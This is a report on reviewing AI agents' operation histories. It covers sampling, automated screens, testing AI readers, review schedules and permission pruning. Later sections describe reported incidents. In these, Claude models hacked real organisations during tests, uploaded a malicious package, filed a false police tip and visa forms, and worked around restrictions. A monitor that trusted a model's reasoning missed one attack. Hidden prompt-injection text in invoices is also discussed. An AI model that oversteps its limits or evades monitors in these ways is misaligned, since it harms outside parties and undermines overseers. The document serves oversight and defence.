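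Rules work less well on language. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a search for cases in which an agent had refused its task. The search began with the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but a manual check showed that models also refused in many other words.

The reviewer should read every high-impact session in full, even if it broke no rule. For the invoice agent, these are the sessions in which it first pays a new account or makes a payment just below the €2,000 cap. The agencies also want reviewers to prioritize cases in which a safeguard stopped the agent or a person refused an action. The agent may have tried to get around the block or refusal in its next steps.

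Dubois and colleagues add a less obvious group, successful runs with suspiciously few steps. The invoice agent usually needs about six tool calls. If it paid a bill after three, it may have skipped checking the contract or looking for duplicates. If all these groups together contain ten sessions in a week, and each takes five minutes to read, the reviewer needs 50 minutes.

### What a random sample can find

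The remaining sessions look ordinary, and there are usually too many to read. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 of them, and 5 are bad because the agent paid a false invoice that broke no rule. The invoice agent would take two years to handle 10,000 invoices, while a large company's agents might take a day.

If *N* is the number of sessions, *k* the number of bad ones and *n* the number that a reviewer reads at random, then approximately:

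chance of reading at least one bad session = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

For a sample of 200, this gives 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 4,500 sessions, almost half of the total.

An automatic screen can narrow the search by flagging sessions for a person to read. If a screen catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 bad sessions on average, along with about 100 of the 9,995 good ones. The reviewer gets about 104 flagged sessions, 4 or 5 of which are bad.

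| Method | Sessions to read | Bad sessions found, on average | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 200 | 200 | 0.1 | 17 hours |
| Random sample of 4,500 | 4,500 | 2.25 | 375 hours |
| Screen | 104 | 4.5 | Almost 9 hours |

The screen does far better than either sample, but the reviewer will see about 22 false alarms for every real problem. People who approve many harmless requests in a row tend to stop looking closely, and the reviewer could too. When bad sessions are this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the catch rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would get only 14 or 15 flags and could read them in little more than an hour. A perfect catch rate would find only half a bad session more on average.

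Random sampling is still necessary because a screen finds only the kinds of problem its designers had in mind. A random sample can reveal a common fault that nobody expected. If the agent misreads the due date on 2% of invoices, a sample of 200 invoices has a 98% chance of including at least one of these errors. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 200 random sessions, the true share of bad ones is probably below 1.5%. That could still mean up to 150 bad sessions in 10,000, so a clean sample is weak evidence against rare fraud.

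The invoice firm could read ten random sessions a week, which would again take about 50 minutes. A fault that affects one invoice in 100 would have about a 10% chance of appearing in any one week's sample, and about a 63% chance of appearing within ten weeks.

### Reading long histories with AI models

A person can read the history of one invoice in five minutes, but other agents produce far longer records. *MemTrace* (2026) examined systems that manage an AI model's memory and found execution logs of more than a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Logs from the most advanced systems came close to ten million tokens, which is also too many for today's models to read in one pass.

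Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, present a program from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. They demonstrate it on an agent that wrote a machine learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 helper agents and generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work it had delegated. Transect processes a history in five stages:

1. It puts the whole run on one timeline, with one turn for each output of the agent.
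2. The reviewer selects the runs to analyse.
3. Simple programs extract recorded facts, such as messages from the operator. AI models then label what the agent was doing at each stage, using categories that the reviewer defined in advance.
4. The program stores all the results in tables.
5. It produces a report in which every label links to the turns behind it.

These links let a reviewer check a label against the original text without reading everything else. The labels can still mislead. For example, Transect classifies helper agents by the instructions they received, and Pilditch and colleagues note that a helper may have done something different.

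Other systems look for patterns across a collection of histories. In the tests in *Insights Generator* (2026), each system had to give the frequency of every pattern, cite at least three to five histories with quotations, and label each finding as confirmed, refuted or left open by the evidence. The invoice firm could require the same of any AI summary of its log. A claim that the agent "sometimes skips the contract check" would then come with a percentage and a list of invoices that the reviewer could open.

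Dubois and colleagues collect practical advice on instructing an AI reader. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, the testing organisation METR and several other institutions. They recommend defining each category with examples that do and do not fit, and adding an "other" category for unforeseen cases. They also advise splitting long histories into smaller parts, because models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. The reader should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the relevant lines, since AI readers sometimes report things that are not in the text.

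An AI reader also takes in any instructions that an attacker hid in an invoice, so it should have no tools, and the firm should not let it close a finding without a person. IPA's handbook treats an AI auditor that reads every input as the most advanced of three levels of log review, and warns that it roughly doubles the usage fees and itself needs tuning and auditing. The invoice firm's fixed rules cover payments well, so it may not need an auditor that reads everything. It could use an AI reader only for the 100 or so emails the agent sends each week, to look for replies that mention another supplier's prices.

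### Testing the AI reader

The sampling example assumed a screen that catches 90% of bad sessions with 1% false alarms. A firm has to measure these rates for its own screen. One way is to plant known faults in good sessions, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did with a simulated customer support desk. The test had 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one fault each. In some copies, the agent refunded a customer without first checking the customer's eligibility.

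One AI reader saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. For four of the six fault types, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so this reader could not tell the two runs apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies.

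A second reader used the same model but saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 correct runs. Both the access and the instructions helped. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference between its flag rates for faults and for correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

Even the better reader missed some faults almost every time. In some copies, the reply included an invented promise, in one of four wordings. The reader flagged one wording every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. A smaller model with the same instructions caught 99% of the faults, but it also flagged every correct run, so its flags didn't help separate faulty runs from correct ones. Both were small models that run on a single workstation, and the leading models would probably do better. But with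 any model, a firm that tests its reader only on faulty sessions could mistake one that flags nearly everything for a good one.

A hundred correct runs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about 360 false flags in 10,000 sessions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the invoice firm would need about 300 good sessions with no false alarms, which is the number of invoices it handles in three weeks.

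Planted faults may differ from real ones, so the firm should also compare the reader's verdicts with human judgements of real sessions. Dubois and colleagues advise including sessions that the reader did not flag, to find out what it misses. The judges should not see the reader's verdicts first. When the refusal study replaced its word search with an AI reader, the reader was 99.0% accurate across four categories on 400 labelled samples. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, though. In *MemTrace*, where people had to work out which part of a system had caused an error, pairs of human judges disagreed in 3% to 46% of cases. If judges disagree often, the firm needs a clearer definition before it can test any reader.

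A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when most sessions fall into one category. If 5 of 10,000 sessions are bad, a reader that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99.95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) used both an AI reader and a rule-based measure to judge whether 1,917 answers were grounded in the agent's tool results. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance, because the AI reader classified only 6.4% as grounded and the rule-based measure only 20.9%. Kappa was therefore (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09.

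The firm should test each category separately, because rare categories can fail while the overall result looks good. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers tested AI models against human coders before using them to label 17,930 turns of conversation. One model failed on the two rarest categories, but a more capable model passed on both. The researchers let the models label the full set only after that, with the instructions frozen. Dubois and colleagues add that a new model needs a new test, even if the instructions stay the same.

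The review still needs human judgements even when several models agree on a label. Pilditch and colleagues stress that such agreement does not show that the label is correct. Transect can use one model repeatedly or several independently, and a further model can recheck doubtful labels and a few random ones. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote among three readings by the same model cost more without a measurable gain.

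Even accurate warnings from an AI reader are useless if nobody receives them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read 100 conversations in full confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI reader had noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of the notes concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order, but the reader could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed nearly all of the notes under "brand voice", and the gate did not use the scores. The missed defects typically involved several turns, as when a customer confirmed an offer made three messages earlier. For the invoice agent, the reader would need a category for each of the firm's rules, access to the whole session,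 and a named person to receive its flags.

### Comparing the agent's account with other records

Suppose the agent emails the courier to say that its €1,600 will arrive on Friday. The reviewer can look up the payment in the payment system and the transfer in the bank's records. If neither exists, the message was false. This comparison is useful because none of the AI readers in Mohammadi's test reliably checked promises in a reply.

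Reviewers should also start from the bank's transfers and check that each one made with the agent's credential appears in the agent's log. If one is missing, someone else may be using the credential. The six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar control for ordinary computer systems, which involves analyzing records across different stores. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST assigns this control to moderate- and high-impact systems.

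### Deciding on findings and stopping the agent

For each finding, the reviewer first checks whether the action took effect. OpenAI advises separating unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised actions that took effect, and judging severity by what changed, what is still active and what else may be exposed. The reviewer then chooses a remedy based on the cause.

| Finding | Probable cause | Response |
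|---|---|---|
| The agent paid the same packaging bill twice under two invoice numbers | Mistake | Recover the money; add a rule that compares amounts and delivery dates |
| The payment system refused €4,200, and the agent tried three smaller sums | Overreach | Block further attempts on a refused invoice |
| A reply quotes a competitor's prices after the agent read an attachment with hidden text | Attack | Stop the agent; check all other sessions with that sender |
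| An approval is missing for a payment to a new account | Unclear | Ask the clerk; fix the record or the approval step |

If the reviewer suspects an attack, the firm has to stop the agent and separately revoke all its credentials, since an intruder may have copied one. Goli adds a third step, cancelling actions already in the queue. The invoice firm may have up to 20 prepared payments awaiting release, and a clerk unaware of the incident could release them.

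OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that covers the problem, then checking that the agent's earlier access and delegated work are contained. The invoice firm can test this by sending the payment system a harmless request with the old credential, which the system should refuse. OpenAI would let software automatically take only those containment steps that people have approved in advance. It also wants firms to write down beforehand who responds and what has to happen before the agent can resume, and to practise the procedure. In a simple drill, the invoice firm could time how long it takes to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and hold the queue on an ordinary working day.

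### How often to review

The agent's limits determine how much the firm could lose before anyone looks:

possible loss before review = daily cap × days between reviews

The invoice agent can prepare up to €40,000 of payments a day, so the firm could lose up to €200,000 between reviews held every five working days. If the firm can bear a loss of at most €80,000, it has to review every two working days, or keep the weekly review and lower the daily cap to €16,000.

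The result is an upper limit that a single review period's losses are unlikely to reach, because an agent that spent its whole cap on false payments would have nothing left for real ones, and suppliers would soon complain. But the formula assumes that the first review finds the problem. If the agent pays one false invoice a week, and the reviewer can find it only by reading 10 random sessions out of each week's 100, discovery takes ten weeks on average. At €2,000 per invoice, the firm would lose about €20,000 by then.

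The delay can be much longer when nobody reviews the history. Goli notes that Services Australia, a government agency, learned only on 10 September 2026 about an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access on 18 June, 12 weeks earlier. With the same delay, the invoice firm could lose up to €2.4 million.

A firm should review daily when it could not bear a few days' losses, or when it can still reverse an action caught within a day or so. For example, a check just before the clerk releases the day's batch of payments from the invoice agent can stop a false payment. The firm could run its fixed rules then each day and leave the slower reading of sessions for the end of the week. The rules would catch detectable duplicates before the firm paid them, but a false invoice that passes every rule could go unnoticed until someone reads the session.

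When an agent could do unacceptable harm within a single day, software has to check its actions continuously and alert someone or pause the agent. Leaks often require this, since a daily cap can't limit the value of a stolen contract. Some harm happens too fast even for continuous checks. The Binance thieves emptied five wallets in four minutes, and a person who got an alert would hardly have had time to open it. Actions that can do harm this quickly need a lower limit or approval beforehand.

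### Review schedules in security standards

Established standards vary widely in how often they require reviews. AU-6, the control on log reviews in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lets each organisation set the frequency and requires a change in the level of review when the risk changes, according to the text reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires reviews at least weekly, according to myctrl.tools' *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*. Another NIST control, AC-6(7), requires organisations to review the privileges of chosen groups of users at intervals each organisation sets, and to remove privileges that are no longer needed.

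PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is stricter about logs. WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily* lists all security events and the logs of every system that handles card data, is critical or performs a security function. For access rights, a copy of the standard from SECURITM says that management must confirm every six months that each user's access is still appropriate. Software accounts fall under a separate requirement, 7.2.5.1, which lets an organisation set the interval through a risk analysis. This requirement would most naturally cover an agent's account.

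| Standard | What to review | How often |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AU-6 | Logs | The organisation decides |
| FedRAMP's value for AU-6 | Logs | At least weekly |
| PCI DSS 10.4.1 | Logs of card, critical and security systems | At least daily |
| NIST AC-6(7) | Privileges of chosen groups of users | The organisation decides |
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts and their access | At least every six months |
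| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Accounts used by software | By risk analysis |

These standards are for computer systems in general, and their review intervals are expert judgements. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Frequently Asked Question* (2014) explains that daily reviews of critical systems help organisations identify compromises and can greatly reduce the exposure from a breach, but it gives no figures.

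IPA's handbook deals specifically with AI systems and sets out levels of log review. At the lowest level, the handbook's minimum for every company, the firm stores its logs and checks them about once a month. For important systems, a person should also look at a small part of the logs every day. The second level adds automatic alerts for suspicious words and patterns, and for departures from the system's normal behaviour, including gradual ones. The third level is the AI auditor. According to the handbook, every level can be expected to miss some problems.

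A monthly check would be too infrequent for the invoice agent, because losses could reach €840,000 over the month's roughly 21 working days. Running the rules daily and reading the logs weekly, as the formula suggests, would satisfy FedRAMP's interval for log review and come close to the daily review in PCI DSS. Permissions change much less often than payments are made, so the firm can review them every three months.

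### Removing unused permissions

The firm's permission table has seven rows, but the systems behind it divide permissions more finely. The mail system, for example, might have separate permissions for reading messages, opening attachments and searching old folders. Suppose the agent has 40 such permissions, some left over from testing, and used 11 of them in the last 90 days.

The other 29 do nothing for the firm at the moment, but an attacker who took over the agent could use any of them. The firm may still need to keep some of them, because a task that comes up once a year has only about a 25% chance of falling within a given 90-day period. The reviewer should look back over 13 months of the log, if the agent has run that long, and ask the accounts manager which tasks are still to come.

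| Unused permissions | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from set-up and testing | 14 | Remove |
| For work that clerks have taken over | 6 | Remove |
| Broader versions of permissions the agent also has in a narrower form | 4 | Remove |
| For rare tasks, such as year-end statements and payments in foreign currency | 4 | Remove, but grant for a limited time when the task comes up |
| For reading the backup supplier database during an outage | 1 | Keep |

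The agent would go from 40 standing permissions to 12. For the four rare ones, the manager can approve a credential that covers one task and expires when the task is done. The six agencies recommend such just-in-time credentials for all high-impact actions. The agent would keep its standing permission for the backup database because it needs the database when nobody may be free to approve a request, and the permission only lets it read one supplier's record.

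When it is unclear whether the agent needs a permission, removing it is usually better. If the agent turns out to need it, the system refuses a request and a clerk handles that invoice. The log also records the refusal, so reviewers will see the mistake at the next review. Switching permissions off for a month before deleting them is safer, because the firm can then restore one in minutes.

The firm should also review the 11 permissions in use, because the agent may have used some it didn't need. If the agent searched old mail folders only once, right after opening an attachment with hidden instructions, the firm should remove that permission and investigate the session. Limits can also be looser than the work requires. If the courier's €1,600 were the largest payment in the 90 days, the firm could lower the cap from €2,000 to €1,700, which would still have allowed every payment the agent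 made in that time. The most the firm could lose in a week would then fall from €200,000 to €170,000.

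## What reviews of operation histories have found and missed

The most detailed public accounts of such reviews come from Anthropic. Between July and October 2026, the company searched hundreds of millions of operation histories from tests, training and other work with its Claude models. The first search missed a break-in. A later one found a false tip that an agent had sent to the police ten weeks earlier.

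### The search for break-ins

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by asking them to find hidden data on a simulated network. In some of these exercises, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. According to an assessment Anthropic published in September, the company had by 30 July scanned about 141,000 histories in which it thought a model could have got online. The scan found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems.

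In the worst of these, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and did so in four separate runs.

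The scan missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an agent to search the histories because there were a great many and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agent did not search a group of histories from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the group in August while collecting records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. One of these histories showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems in January.

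Anthropic then ran a much broader search in two stages. The first stage flagged histories with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second, Claude read every flagged history.

| Search | Histories covered | Serious incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| July scan | About 141,000 | 3 |
| August scan of the overlooked group | Not published | 1 more |
| Wider search, first stage | About 481 million, of which it flagged 9.2 million | – |
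| Wider search, second stage | 9.2 million | The same 4, and no others as severe |

The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged histories. At five minutes each, one person would need about 380 working years to read all the flagged histories, and these seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a review of this size.

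The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number to test a search on. A search that catches only 47% of serious incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, if the four were a random sample. Anthropic also knew by then what the four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot.

### From break-ins to unwanted forms

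Having found nothing else as serious, Anthropic began looking for milder misbehaviour and reported the results in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. According to Park's Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the search started with hacking tests that should have been offline, then moved on to tests with deliberate internet access. It now also covers lower-risk records, the company's internal use of Claude, and training environments that can reach the internet.

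The report sorts the cases into four categories:

| What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on someone else's server through a basic software flaw | A university's public analysis tool failed, so the agent exploited a flaw to run its calculation on the university's server |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The agent sent the police an invented tip |
| Got around a token or a fee that protected data | The agent found an access token in the settings of a local government's map site and requested the data directly |
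| Used link shorteners to get around limits in its web tool | The agent shortened an address that was too long for the tool |

The tasks in these examples were ordinary jobs that companies also give to agents, such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms, and none of them called for an attack. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's term for most of the cases, "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The invoice agent would be doing the same if it split a refused €4,200 payment into three smaller ones.

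Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. According to Park, the company knew of no case that involved customer data or its own internal systems. Outsiders cannot easily check this judgement, because Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

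One of the forms may have been a visa application. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete applications in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load. Cross works for a small news site, so the details need some caution, but they fit Park's summary, which describes an agent that turned to a real form when the practice one would not open.

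### Why Anthropic cut off the internet

Most of the cases came from tests on the live internet. Park explains that the company ran them there because searching the web for obscure information is hard to reproduce realistically offline, and because a developer who wants to compare its model with others has to run the test as everyone else does. The company also runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear.

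Anthropic considered the harm small, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures worked. This is the clearest published example of a review leading to a restriction. The drawback is that the company can no longer run those tests in the usual way and compare the results.

Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by stating in each task which targets, actions and parts of the network were in scope. It doesn't rely on clearer instructions alone, because people give agents vague tasks every day. Anthropic's September assessment had been firmer about the break-ins. The company believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. On this account, the missing restriction allowed the break-ins, and the review only measured the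 damage afterwards.

### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the agent invented a message from someone who said they might have information and recalled seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the page.

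Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police then found the message in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why the site marked it as spam, so it is unclear whether a safeguard or luck kept it from the investigators. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

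The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A reviewer who checked the history only against those instructions might have approved it, since a false tip is not obviously "destructive". The invoice firm's rule that replies may discuss only the recipient's own invoices has the same weakness if nobody has considered that the agent might, for example, make a promise to a supplier.

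Most of the delay came before anyone had looked for this kind of case. A fixed rule that listed every form an agent had sent to an outside website would have brought up the tip at the next review, within seven days if reviews were weekly. Permitting the agent to submit forms only on listed sites would have blocked the tip.

The nine-day delay between discovery and notification is a separate problem. An outsider who receives false information from an agent may act on it, and the agent's operator may be the only one who knows it is false. A firm's response plan should therefore also name who contacts outsiders and how soon. If the invoice agent had falsely told a supplier that a payment was on its way, the supplier would want to learn of the error before shipping the next order.

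### How often reviews find something

The UK AI Security Institute found a far higher rate of misbehaviour in a much smaller set of histories. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the Institute's 43 runs of a hacking exercise (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

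At the other extreme, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives results from routine monitoring. This digest of one of the company's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) reports that the agent got around a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions (the model's individual outputs) and transferred data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%. If each of the invoice agent's 30,000 tool calls a year counted as one completion, a rate of 0.01% would mean three workarounds a year.

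These rates depend mostly on what the agents were doing. A hacking exercise gives an agent many more opportunities to attack a real system than routine work does. The rates also include only the violations the reviewer noticed, so if a monitor misses half of them, the published figure is half the true one. A firm would learn little about its own agent from either number and should measure the rate in its own histories.

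Some reviews find faults in an agent's environment before those faults cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated checks of histories from recent internal tests of unreleased models. The checks found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox set up by the company's own tools, but they did find several configuration errors that models had made use of. None of these errors led to a compromise of outside systems. The invoice firm might similarly notice in its log that the agent can open a folder it never needed, and remove that access before anyone exploits it.

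Other companies publish less. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. A count of findings is little help in estimating how common such behaviour is unless the company also says how many histories it searched.

### How well reviewers judge what they read

Reviewers also have to interpret the histories they find, and Anthropic changed its interpretation. In July, it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. It added that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

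The company reached the second verdict partly by re-running models from chosen points in the histories with altered evidence. When the company made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models had done similar things for different reasons, and a reader could not reliably have learned this from their explanations.

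The invoice firm could use a simple version of this method to distinguish an attack from a mistake. Suppose the agent paid a bill twice after reading a reminder with odd text in the margin. The firm could rerun the session 20 times in a test copy disconnected from the real payment system, then 20 more times without the odd text. If the duplicate payment appears in most of the first group and none of the second, the text probably caused it. The firm would need the original message and the exact versions of the model and tools, which is another reason to record them.

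Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the break-ins:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| The hacking safeguards of Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

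The last monitor failed on the worst incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. The numbers are tiny, and the company was testing its own products on cases it already knew, but the failure is still a good reason to have a reviewer, whether a person or a model, judge the agent's actions before reading its explanation. The UK AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing.

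In the smaller studies by Mohammadi and by Zhang and colleagues, automatic reviewers also missed many faults. Less is known about how much people miss. Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic reviewers with human readings, which cannot reveal defects that the human readers overlooked. In *MemTrace*, human judges disagreed about the cause of an error in almost half of the cases for some systems, and at least one judge had to be wrong each time they disagreed.

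### How many organisations can audit their agents

About half of organisations think they could review everything their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 such decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees for the security vendor Cequence Security, which published results on permissions.

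| Answer | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI may now take actions that needed a person's approval a year ago | 70% | 1,100 respondents |
| We have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems | 84% | 1,100 respondents |
| We can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | 1,100 respondents |
| We are confident that our agents have no more access than they need | 94% | 202 respondents |
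| We give agents least-privilege access | 33% | 202 respondents |

In both surveys, far fewer people agreed with the more specific question. Someone may feel well informed because a dashboard lists the company's agents, then realise it doesn't show which records an agent opened on a given day. Even the 49% could be too high, since nobody asked respondents to produce the history of a particular action. In the smaller survey, the organisations without least privilege gave their agents broad standing permissions and reviewed them periodically, rarely or never.

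Security companies have a commercial interest in such results. Raghu Nandakumara, who comments on the larger survey in the article by Zorz, is a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems. His explanation is still plausible. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organisations plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, but they rarely do. A scheduled review would at least set a date for doing so.

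TechRadar's *Love and hate* describes an earlier survey of 353 IT professionals by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. It found that nearly half of the IT teams did not fully know what their agents were accessing each day. Its questions were too different from later ones to show whether this has since improved.

A full audit may be easier for a small firm than for a large one. The invoice firm has one agent, seven rows of permissions and about 120 tool calls a day, and it can compare its log with the payment system's in an afternoon.

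### Harm that a review cannot undo

Reviewing an agent's operation history cannot undo a database theft or a payment to a fraudster. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a malicious package was online for about an hour. Fifteen systems had run it by the time anyone read the history, and a daily review would also have been too late.

The usual response is to do some of the reviewing before actions run. After the break-ins, Anthropic deployed a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Similarly, the hold on the invoice agent's prepared payments gives a clerk a chance to step in before they are sent.

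Late reviews can still prevent a repetition. If Cross's dates are right, agents sent visa forms in May and again in August, so a review in June could have stopped the second batch. A single bad action is often a sign of a lasting fault, such as a missing rule, that will cause more bad actions.

There is some evidence that organisations catch problems in time. TechInformed reports that 65% of respondents to the EMA survey had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. For 29% this had a measurable impact, while 36% caught the problem before it did material harm. It is unclear how many of these near misses were found by reviewing histories rather than through an alert, a refused request or luck.

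### Valid credentials and missing histories

An agent's misuse of a valid credential can look like normal work. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 found that more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Its chief executive, David Goldschlag, attributes the problem to agents inheriting people's permissions and using shared accounts.

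Giving each agent a separate identity solves part of this problem by showing who acted. A reviewer can tell whether the action was right only by comparing it with the task. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months, but nothing there connected it to an AI model. The agent's history contained both the tip and the task of making up examples, which together showed that the tip was false.

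Outsiders sometimes notice a problem with an agent before its operator does, or independently. Park writes that Anthropic had found its agents' use of link shorteners on its own, and that the operator of da.gd, a link shortener, also reported it. The invoice firm should give suppliers an address for complaints about the agent's messages and include every complaint in the next review. Suppliers know which goods they delivered and what they were promised, so they can recognise errors that look fine in the firm's log.

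Missing histories are harder to deal with, because a reviewer may not know they exist. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 15% said more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Nobody is likely to review the history of an agent without an owner. Another organisation can also hold the histories, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which the Institute ran and reported itself.

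Reviewers can find some of these gaps by comparing the log with other systems' records or checking the list of credentials in use. Anthropic found its overlooked histories only because it had to hand records over to METR, which suggests that preparing records for an outsider can be a useful test. Each review should also record how many histories it covered and how many runs took place. If the invoice agent handled 100 invoices in a week and the reviewer's software searched 93 histories, the firm should look for the other seven before concluding that nothing went wrong that week.
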